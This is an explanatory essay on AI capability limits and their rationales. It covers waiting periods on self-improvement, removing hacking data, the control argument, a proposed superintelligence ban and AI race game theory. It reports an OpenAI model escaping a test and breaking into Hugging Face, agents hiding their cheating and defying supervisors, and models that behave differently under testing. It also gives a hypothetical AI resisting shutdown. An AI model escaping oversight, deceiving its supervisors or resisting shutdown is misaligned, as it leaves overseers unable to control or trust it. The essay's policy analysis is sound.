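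As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, rather than on perplexity alone, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan would instead combine measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the harms people fear, but they require tests, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it.

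### How soon one model may improve the next

Amodei would limit the speed of development instead of its end point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies should assess the risks of their frontier models.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders should test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators should work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
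4. A speed limit should prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Government and industry should pace the frontier of AI.

Amodei uses "full" recursive self-improvement to mean self-improvement that continues without any human intervention or understanding. At the other extreme, AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code that filters data. Amodei wants a principled line between the two, and his answer is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In a passage Lifland quotes, he adds that a qualified agency could later lengthen the period substantially.

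Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times reported that this period could get longer (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, 2026). According to Parekh, Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

A 14-day wait does not delay progress by 14 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If research runs at speed s₀ with the old model and s₁ with the new one, a wait of W days costs

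delay = W × (1 − s₀/s₁).

If the new model would make research 25 per cent faster, s₀/s₁ is 0.8 and a 14-day wait sets the company back 2.8 days. If it would double the speed of research, the same wait sets the company back seven days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days sets it back 30 to 45. A fixed wait therefore slows a company more when AI contributes more to building AI, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it.

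These delays add up over several generations of models, though perhaps not to much. Lifland's group estimated them with a more detailed model of AI development. The estimates are medians, and the group considers them very uncertain.

| Restriction | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
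| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same modelling, the six-week postponement of pretraining delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's research continues during the postponement, so the later run can start with better methods.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits would add up to at most 84 days. A waiting period does not depend on how much safety researchers accomplish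 in that time, so when it ends, the company may go ahead even if no one has learned anything.

It is harder to define when a waiting period should begin and what it should forbid than to count its days. Amodei's law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by making ten small improvements, each too minor to qualify. Lifland's estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait generously assumed that the wait applied to every such improvement. The rule would also need to cover unfinished versions of a model, since a company could otherwise use one before training officially ended. An inspector would have to judge what each project was for, because a tool that finds errors in code helps both safety and capability researchers.

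Inspectors would have more evidence if companies published better records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. The first measure bears directly on self-improvement. If AI did 40 per cent of a company's research before a wait and still did 40 per cent during it, the wait would have restricted which model did the research but not how much of it people handed to AI.

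Amodei would also let the government block a company from releasing a model, or from training or using it internally, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Unlike a waiting period, this power could stop a model altogether. But officials would have to judge the risk directly, and Lifland doubts they could avoid contested decisions while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

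### Leaving a skill out

The Chinese company Moonshot limited one ability, hacking, instead of slowing all of them. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33 per cent.

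The omission doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the score still rose by 48 points from one model to the next, compared with 57.5 had there been no omission, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. The loss was probably small because a hacker needs much the same knowledge as a programmer. Someone who understands how a program handles passwords can often see how to get round them, and Moonshot could hardly remove that understanding without making the model worse at writing programs.

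This approach targets the harm fairly directly and has little effect on users who don't need the skill. It does hinder security engineers, who look for weaknesses by attacking their own systems. Leaving information out of the training data should work better for rare, specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular pathogen more contagious, because a model can't easily work that out from everything else it has read.

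Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November and can't take them back. Anyone with enough chips and skill can now train the model further on the missing material. A user can also supply such material by pasting a hacking manual into a request. Leaving out one skill also doesn't protect against harms nobody has thought of, because a developer can only remove material it already knows is dangerous.

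### How the measures compare

The clearest measures are the least directly related to the harm. Inspectors can count computing operations or days fairly reliably, but a dangerous model might need few operations, and a waiting period may end before anyone has made the model safe. Autonomy, generality and intelligence together are closer to what people fear, but inspectors would disagree about them most.

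| What the limit measures | Clarity | How a developer could evade it | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High, and known before training | Use better algorithms, or hide a small cluster | Weak, and weaker each year under a fixed cap |
| Compute for running a model | High for one cluster | Spread the work over several clusters | Moderate: restricts speed and scale |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Low | Add token human approval, or let customers supply the autonomy | Strong |
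| Perplexity | High within one company, low between companies | Rely on reinforcement learning, or change the tokens or training data | Moderate for monitoring, weak for capability as a whole |
| Waiting time between models | High for the days, low for what they forbid | Make many small improvements, or relabel research | Indirect: depends on how people use the time |
| Omitted training material | High if inspectors can see the data | Restore the material later | Strong, but only for known dangers |

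## What reason could fix the height of a limit on AI

A government could write any of these measures into law, but it would still need a reason to set the limit at one number rather than another. Some people who want to limit AI fear losing control of it. Others think people could lose their influence or purpose even if AI stayed under control. Many argue that weaker systems would provide most of the benefits, and a few worry that AI might suffer. These reasons support different limits, and some don't concern capability at all.

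### Losing control

MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches the human level.
2. A superintelligent system will probably pursue goals, and with present methods they will probably be the wrong ones.
3. People could not correct or stop such a system once it was working against them.
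4. So nobody should build one with present methods.

MIRI supports the first step with the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the strongest. Andrea Miotti (2026), who founded the campaign group ControlAI, adds in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that engineers grow a modern AI system from data rather than writing it line by line, and can't then read off how it works. Miotti cites Amodei's estimate that people understand about 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models.

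Suppose a health ministry asks an AI to save as many lives as possible, and the AI works out that it will save fewer if officials switch it off. The AI then has a reason to stop them from doing so, even though it isn't hostile and everybody involved meant well.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford and is not the Kaplan who works at Anthropic, replied to Miotti in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He thinks intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty, and that it comes in many kinds. If so, there is no single point at which AI overtakes people, so a treaty could not use one as its limit. He concludes that a government could enforce Miotti's ban only by stopping all related research.

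This is a good objection to a law against AI that is "smarter than people", but it is weaker against the argument about control. People could lose control of a system that beat them at hacking, persuasion and planning, even if it was worse than them at other tasks, such as writing poetry. The argument therefore gives a reason to watch those three abilities in particular.

Jerry Kaplan also says that computers have no goals except the ones people give them. He was writing the day after news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the model to look for complex attacks, and that once free it simply finished its assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) later reported that more than a thousand agents tried to hide their cheating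 and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. So AI can escape control while pursuing only the task people set it. The case is weaker evidence that people couldn't have stopped the agents, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion and both companies fixed the flaws.

The third step is easier to dispute. People control plenty of things they can't match or fully understand. A bank's directors may not understand what their best trader does, but they cap how much she can risk, keep her out of the accounts department and make two people sign for large transfers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a related view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think changes in people and organisations will determine the pace of its effects. They call society's resilience the most neglected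 defence. If they are right, how capable AI can safely become depends partly on the institutions around it.

But the bank's rules work because the auditors are about as clever as the trader and have no reason to side with her. If the trader, the auditor and the regulator's assistant were all copies of one AI model, they might share blind spots or work together, as OpenAI's agents did. Good institutions can raise the level of AI capability at which people lose control, but nobody has shown that they can keep raising it forever.

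Nobody has measured where that level is, either. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. Their findings are a reason to be wary of precise probabilities of disaster. But they searched for papers in September 2024 and left out blogs and books, where much of this debate takes place, so we can't judge from their review whether MIRI is right.

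The control argument therefore supports a conditional limit. MIRI's conclusion applies only to systems built with something like present knowledge, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until people have developed and applied proper safeguards, which might take decades. Until then, the limit sits where people can still check what a system does and stop it, and it rises as they get better at both.

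The argument supports a fixed ceiling only if someone can show that adequate control is impossible. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that people can never fully control a superintelligence. But nobody fully controls a dam or an airline either, so he would also need to show that the remaining risk must always be too great.

### Keeping a say

Suppose developers solve the control problem, and an AI gives such good advice that a town's council, school and clinic follow all of it, as do most couples wondering whether to marry. Everything in the town works, but its people no longer decide anything important or do any work that somebody else needs. If deciding and being useful are part of a good life, they have lost something that better results can't replace. A safe AI would cause this loss as surely as a dangerous one, so on this argument people should stop before they build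 an AI that good.

The Catholic Church has made a version of this argument. In *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note that Pope Francis approved, two Vatican departments wrote that AI should complement human intelligence and not replace it. In his message for World Communications Day in 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned that people who surrender their thinking and imagination to machines are burying their talents.

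Neither text specifies a ceiling on AI capability, and *Antiqua et nova* contains a reason not to set one at the human level. It bases human dignity on people's creation in the image of God and denies that a person's worth depends on skills or achievements, so a machine with greater skills would not diminish that dignity. People who don't believe in God can also accept that worth doesn't depend on skill, since hardly anyone thinks a baby matters less than an adult for being less clever.

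In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, rejects the comparison implied by the word "superhuman". She thinks that a faster problem-solver without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence isn't more than human in any sense that matters, and that calling AI superhuman encourages everyone to value human agency less. She still wants governments to control unreliable AI in weapons and essential services. But a law that set its limit at the point where AI surpasses human beings would accept the comparison she rejects.

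One objection is that people may choose to delegate. A patient who tells her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best has made a decision, and a father who lets an AI plan the week's meals may have more time for his children. If the townspeople freely chose to follow the AI's advice every time, a ban meant to protect their choices would take that one away.

That depends on whether they can still refuse. Illich's point about cars applies to a patient who would rather not use AI, who has no alternative once the clinic stops employing a doctor who can diagnose without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to governments, which listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' labour and taxes. If machines did the work and generated the state's revenue, citizens could keep their votes and lose most of their bargaining power. Ministries and companies might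 all delegate freely, with a sensible reason for every step, without anybody having chosen the result.

The loss of purpose is harder to judge. Computers have outplayed the world's best chess players since the late 1990s, yet huge numbers of people still play, because they play for the sake of the game. A nurse is in a different position if she values her work partly because her patients need her.

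This argument can support a permanent limit because no safety test could answer it. But the limit would apply to the authority people give AI, which depends little on how capable the AI is. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud after using a risk-scoring program, far simpler than a chatbot, to help select claims for investigation. A highly capable system that only answered mathematicians' questions would not take away anyone's say.

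A legislature that accepted the argument might let only people decide whom to imprison or whether to go to war, and require hospitals to keep staff who can work without AI. To justify a ceiling on capability, it would also have to assume that people always end up handing power to whatever is most capable. Competition makes that plausible for companies, but it is less obvious for courts, which could have replaced juries with panels of experts long ago.

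### Whether lesser systems would do enough good

A ban is easier to accept if it gives up few benefits. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who wants to ban superintelligence, said that his bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The underlying argument is that narrow or closely supervised systems could supply most of the benefits of AI, while most of the danger comes from systems that are neither. On this argument, people should stop at the first kind, because going further would add a lot of danger for little extra benefit.

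Some of the best evidence for "most" comes from Jerry Kaplan, an opponent of the ban. He writes in Persuasion that road accidents kill more than a million people a year and that driverless vehicles could reduce the harm by 80 to 90 per cent. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles similarly found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Kaplan adds that his Stanford colleagues in fields from chemistry to history say AI is already speeding up their work, without any superintelligence.

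Those are large shares of particular problems, but the claim that lesser systems could supply most of the benefit is about the total. Preventing four-fifths of a million road deaths would reduce the world's yearly deaths by only 1.3 per cent. On Bostrom's assumptions, a successful superintelligence would add 1,360 years to the average remaining life, so lesser systems would have to add more than 680 to supply most of the benefit. There is no evidence that they could, or that a superintelligence would add 1,360. Reports of faster research support the claim less than they seem to, because a chemist who works twice as fast may not find twice as many drugs.

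The claim is stronger for supervised systems than for narrow ones. The OpenAI model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics was a general language model, so a rule that allowed only narrow systems might have prevented those results. But mathematicians can check a proof before they rely on it, so they didn't need a system that acted without supervision.

How large a share the lesser systems must supply depends on the risk of going further. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, superintelligence would add 60 if it went well, and lesser systems would add a fraction f of those 60 at no risk. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, people can expect more years from stopping at the lesser systems when

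40 + 60f > 100 × (1 − p),

which is the same as p > 0.6 × (1 − f). If lesser systems supply nine-tenths of the benefit, a risk above 6 per cent is too high. If they supply half, the figure is 30 per cent, and if they supply only a tenth, it is 54 per cent. So a ban can be worthwhile even when lesser systems supply much less than most of the good, provided the risk is great enough.

The formula also shows why the argument's ceiling moves. As p falls towards zero, stopping makes sense only if the lesser systems supply practically everything. Someone who believes in sufficiency could keep the ceiling fixed, but would find that hard to defend to a patient whose disease only a more capable system could cure.

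### Suffering machines

In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium, lasting until 2050, on research that aims to create conscious AI or knowingly risks doing so. His paper, "Artificial Suffering", starts from the premise that a conscious system might be able to suffer. Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness, so developers might create such a system without realising it, and could then copy it. A million copies running for one day would together have more than 2,700 years of experience. Metzinger thought it wrong to risk suffering on that scale while people know so little about it.

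Vallor sees nothing to worry about in present systems. She writes that an AI tool is "dark inside" and can't feel pain or joy. She may be right, but Metzinger's argument rests on the lack of an agreed theory, and without one she would probably struggle to prove her claim to somebody who disagreed.

Later writers have mostly accepted the problem and looked for milder remedies. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that regulation should run ahead of current technology, because AI may change faster than governments can respond. He wanted panels of ordinary citizens to help judge which precautions are proportionate. Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas (2025) proposed principles under which research on AI consciousness could continue in stages, with safeguards. A complete ban would stop research that people may need to find out which systems can suffer.

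A maximiser, who simply adds up good and bad experiences, has a different objection. If an AI can suffer, perhaps it can also be happy, and developers could then copy happiness as easily as suffering. Metzinger gives priority to preventing suffering. Many people would agree with him where the sufferer never had a chance to refuse, but a maximiser would want to know whether happiness or suffering was more likely.

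Whoever is right, Metzinger's argument gives little guidance on how capable AI should become, because capability and feeling don't have to occur together. A mouse feels pain but can't do algebra, and an AI system might prove theorems without feeling anything. A limit on capability could therefore forbid systems that feel nothing and permit systems that suffer. The argument instead supports a rule that people should not build systems that might be conscious until they can tell whether those systems suffer.

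### A prohibition that can lift and one that can't

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 and the bill that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 both oppose superintelligence but differ on when that opposition should end. The bill also contains a separate pause.

| Measure | What it stops | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 Statement | Development of superintelligence | When there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
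| The Casar–Sanders ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Never, unless Congress repeals it |
| The Casar–Sanders pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | When a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its full staff and has set clear rules |

Of the Statement's two conditions, scientific consensus would address the fear of losing control, and public buy-in allows for the argument about agency, since people could reject even a safe superintelligence. The Statement doesn't specifically address whether the AI might suffer, unless "safely" covers the AI's own safety.

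Sanders had used the Statement before. His March 2026 bill would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). A draft of the bill quoted the Statement's conditions among its findings (U.S. Senate, 2026). Six months later, he and Casar proposed a permanent ban without those conditions.

Their reasons still sound conditional. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Sanders asking whether people really want a superintelligence that could act independently of human control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar as saying on 1 December, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Both remarks support a ban for as long as people can't control such a system. A Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill told Cappelletti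 that a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", which falls short of supporting a permanent ban. Another supporter, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that nobody should be playing such games. That is close to Jonas's rule, which is also usually conditional.

A permanent ban can be sensible even if the reasons for it are temporary. Congress can repeal any law, so "permanent" means that the people who want superintelligence must win a vote to get it. Under the Statement's approach, somebody instead has to declare that scientists agree and the public approves, and companies with billions at stake would press for an early declaration. But a legislator whose only stated reason for the ban is that researchers can't yet control superintelligence should expect to be asked why it should continue once they can. If he would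 still vote to keep the ban, he needs the argument about agency, or Jonas's claim about what is essential to human life, and he ought to make it openly.

The ban also needs a definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that people could easily modify to do so. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill itself covers a system that beats human performance in *most* domains or tasks. The limit had therefore risen within three weeks, because a system that only matched people no longer counted.

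Both versions, like OpenAI's proposal, leave open which humans a model is compared with, and present models may already beat an average adult in a large share of written work. "Most domains" is also unclear, and whether an engineer faces up to 20 years in prison could depend on which list of domains the court uses. Suppose officials list ten domains and a model beats people in six. If they merge three of those six into a single domain called science, the model beats people in four out of eight, which is not most.

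The bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, without comparing the system to people. This definition follows directly from the control argument and would include a dangerous system that was very bad at most things. Testing for this ability is difficult because nobody can safely let a system overthrow a government to see whether it can. Officials would have to infer the ability from lesser signs.

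Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people and modifying their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. The difference matters because a strict ban on systems that can deceive might apply to existing models that are far less capable than anything people would call superintelligent. OpenAI's agents, for example, tried to hide what they were doing at Hugging Face.

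The pause relies on a training compute threshold, a hundred times lower than Aguirre's cap, so it too would weaken as algorithms improved. Its end point is also only loosely connected to the danger. The department could hire everyone it needs and publish clear rules before anyone knows how to control a more capable system. Or Congress could refuse to pay for the staff, and the pause would continue even if researchers had solved the control problem. The control argument supports a pause that lasts until there is evidence of control, so ending it once the regulator is working makes sense mainly if the regulator will then demand that evidence. The bill does require companies to get approval before they deploy advanced AI.

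The argument that lesser systems bring enough benefit supports the Statement and the ban about equally, since both would leave people free to use those systems. It supports the pause less, because the pause would also delay work on the general models that scientists now use. Roll Call reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

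The bill does not seem designed to address Metzinger's concern about suffering, since it would let companies make millions of simpler systems that might suffer, provided none was too capable. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A legislator who thinks that AI can have experiences has a good reason to stop people from building a superintelligence, but might hesitate to order an existing one destroyed.

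## Whether a limit binds when rivals ignore it

A ban passed by Congress would leave companies in other countries free to continue, and a company that stops on its own does not restrict its rivals. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, defended arms exports by saying that if Britain stopped, then "someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*). AI companies reason similarly. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training until its safety measures were ready, and Coinlive reports that Jared Kaplan called such a promise meaningless if competitors continue.

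The argument runs as follows:

1. If this company stops, a rival will build the same system at about the same time.
2. The rival's system will be at least as dangerous.
3. So stopping would prevent no harm.
4. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
5. So the company may build the system.

Step 3 is the conclusion that stopping is useless, and step 5 is the conclusion that building is permitted. The first two steps are predictions about particular rivals in the next few years, so they could be true even though not everything that can be made will be made. Step 4 is a moral principle, and someone who accepts the predictions can still reject it.

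### The stolen lunches

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The bandits then begin to have moral doubts, so on the next raid each takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a hundredth of it.

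This answers an engineer who says her part in a project of a thousand people is too small to matter, but not a company that expects a rival to replace it. If one bandit had stayed home, every villager would have kept a bean, but if another man had taken his place, they would have kept nothing.

Glover dealt separately with the argument that someone else would do the work anyway, using the example of a scientist offered a job developing chemical weapons. He accepted that refusing would be pointless if it changed nothing, but thought it usually changed something. The scientist could do useful research instead. His refusal might make colleagues think less of weapons work, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, as when people stop buying a currency because others have stopped. Glover conceded that an obscure scientist with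 a large family and no other prospects might do better to take the job, whereas a refusal by Bertrand Russell would have been widely noticed. A leading AI company is much more like Russell, because its rivals, its engineers and the government would all notice if it stopped.

Other people reject step 4 outright. Glover quotes Solzhenitsyn's line that the lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through me. Glover objects that people who live by this may avoid guilt themselves while others suffer the consequences. This objection is strong when taking part would save somebody. But if a rival would build exactly the same system anyway, a company that builds it saves nobody and only gains the profits.

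Some companies say they would do better than whoever replaced them. Amodei writes that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that Anthropic set out to show that a careful company can succeed. If a rival's system would be more dangerous, the company has a real reason to build. But that reason holds only while the company is more careful than its rivals, and it weakens with every safeguard the company gives up because rivals haven't matched it.

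### Two companies and two games

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, can each race to build a powerful AI or hold back. If they make the same choice, each earns 50. If only one races, it earns 90 and the other earns 10. Each company that races also has an independent chance q of causing a disaster, which would leave both with nothing.

If q is 20 per cent, a company that races alone can expect 0.8 × 90, or 72. If both race, each can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 50, or 32. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

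| q = 20% | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| **Alder races** | 72, 8 | 32, 32 |

Alder does better by racing whatever Birch does. It expects 72 rather than 50 if Birch keeps to the limit, and 32 rather than 8 if Birch races. Birch is in the same position, so both race and expect 32, although both would prefer the 50 they could expect if both kept to the limit. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Now suppose q is 60 per cent.

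| q = 60% | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 50, 50 | 4, 36 |
| **Alder races** | 36, 4 | 8, 8 |

Alder now does best by holding back if Birch does too, but should still race if Birch races. This is an *assurance game*, because each company would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would. With these numbers, Alder should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 22 per cent chance that Birch will.

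The two games differ only in how likely the companies think a disaster is. The first becomes the second when that probability, q, rises above about 44 per cent, because 90 × (1 − q) then falls below 50. Above 80 per cent, Alder should hold back even if Birch races. The 44 per cent threshold also depends on what the companies believe about the payoffs. It would drop to 21 per cent if they counted a disaster as a loss of 100 instead of as zero. It would drop to 17 per cent if disaster still counted as zero but racing alone brought in only 60, leaving 40 for the other company. People who expect the winner to take nearly everything will therefore race at risks that would deter people who expect to share the market.

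Step 3 of the argument fails in both games. When q is 20 per cent, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent with one racer and 36 per cent with two, so Alder makes everyone safer by stopping even if Birch carries on. Alder's real complaint is that stopping costs it money, which doesn't show that stopping is useless.

Real people may not calculate like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of anonymous players ran rival companies for about ten rounds, choosing safe or unsafe development in each. Players chose safe development less often when they fell behind. A game between strangers is only a rough guide to how companies decide, but the result suggests that a company is most likely to break a limit when it is losing.

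### How many teams, and what they know

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI in which teams choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

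In the model's *Nash equilibrium*, no team could do better by changing only its own choice. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with e = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 |
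|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make disaster more likely in all these cases. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it gives up little by planning to take risks if it wins. A higher μ reduces the risk because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less. Lower enmity also reduces it. If e falls to 0.5 while μ is 1 and no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the risk drops from 50 per cent to zero for two teams and from 80 to 60 per cent for five.

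Teams' knowledge of where they stand makes things worse, which surprised Armstrong and his colleagues. A team that knows its lead is only 0.1 must keep its safety level no higher than 0.1 to stay in front, whereas a team that doesn't know its position chooses an intermediate level.

The teams in the model can't make agreements, which weakens its apparent case against letting companies see one another's progress. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy hinders the trust an agreement would need. An inspector could confirm that Birch is keeping to a limit without telling Alder how close behind Birch is. Without inspectors, companies may learn about a breach late. The race model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a delay, because companies often keep their best models internal at first.

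### What the companies did in 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Besides the speed of recent progress, he was worried by the Hugging Face break-in. He thought that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
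2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The first step would help a lot in an assurance game, where Alder mainly needs to know what Birch is doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alder would race even if it were certain Birch was holding back, so someone would have to penalise racing.

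Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right", and Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. We can't tell from their replies which game they think they are playing, because in both games everyone prefers joint restraint to a joint race. *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), an AFP analysis published by Geo News, concludes that no leading company would risk easing off alone. It also quotes David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, who told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic, since they could owe huge damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He meant this as a criticism, but such liability gives a company more reason to hold back, whatever its motives.

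In late September, as reports mounted of AI agents exceeding their instructions, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

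OpenAI had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer. The monitoring system it introduced at that time adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass this cost on to customers. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

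In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune (2025) that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions. The pauses count somewhat against his claim, since OpenAI accepted a disadvantage that its rivals didn't share. But the disadvantage was small, OpenAI had its own reasons to stop agents that were getting onto government websites without permission, and no leading company is yet known to have held back alone for a year.

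### When restraint looks like a cartel

Companies could escape a prisoner's dilemma by signing a binding agreement, but the agreement may be illegal. Competition law forbids the only two bakers in a town from agreeing to bake less, because that would raise the price of bread. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

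The subscribers have a point, because a slowdown could leave them paying more for worse models. Unlike the bakers' customers, though, they might also be among the victims of a disaster. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every company, since the companies would then not need an agreement among themselves. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that when Amodei asked for federal rules again on 1 December, his proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

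### Whether states share an interest

An American law would still leave other governments free to race. Several leaders addressed this when the UN General Assembly opened in September. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared on 21 September that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

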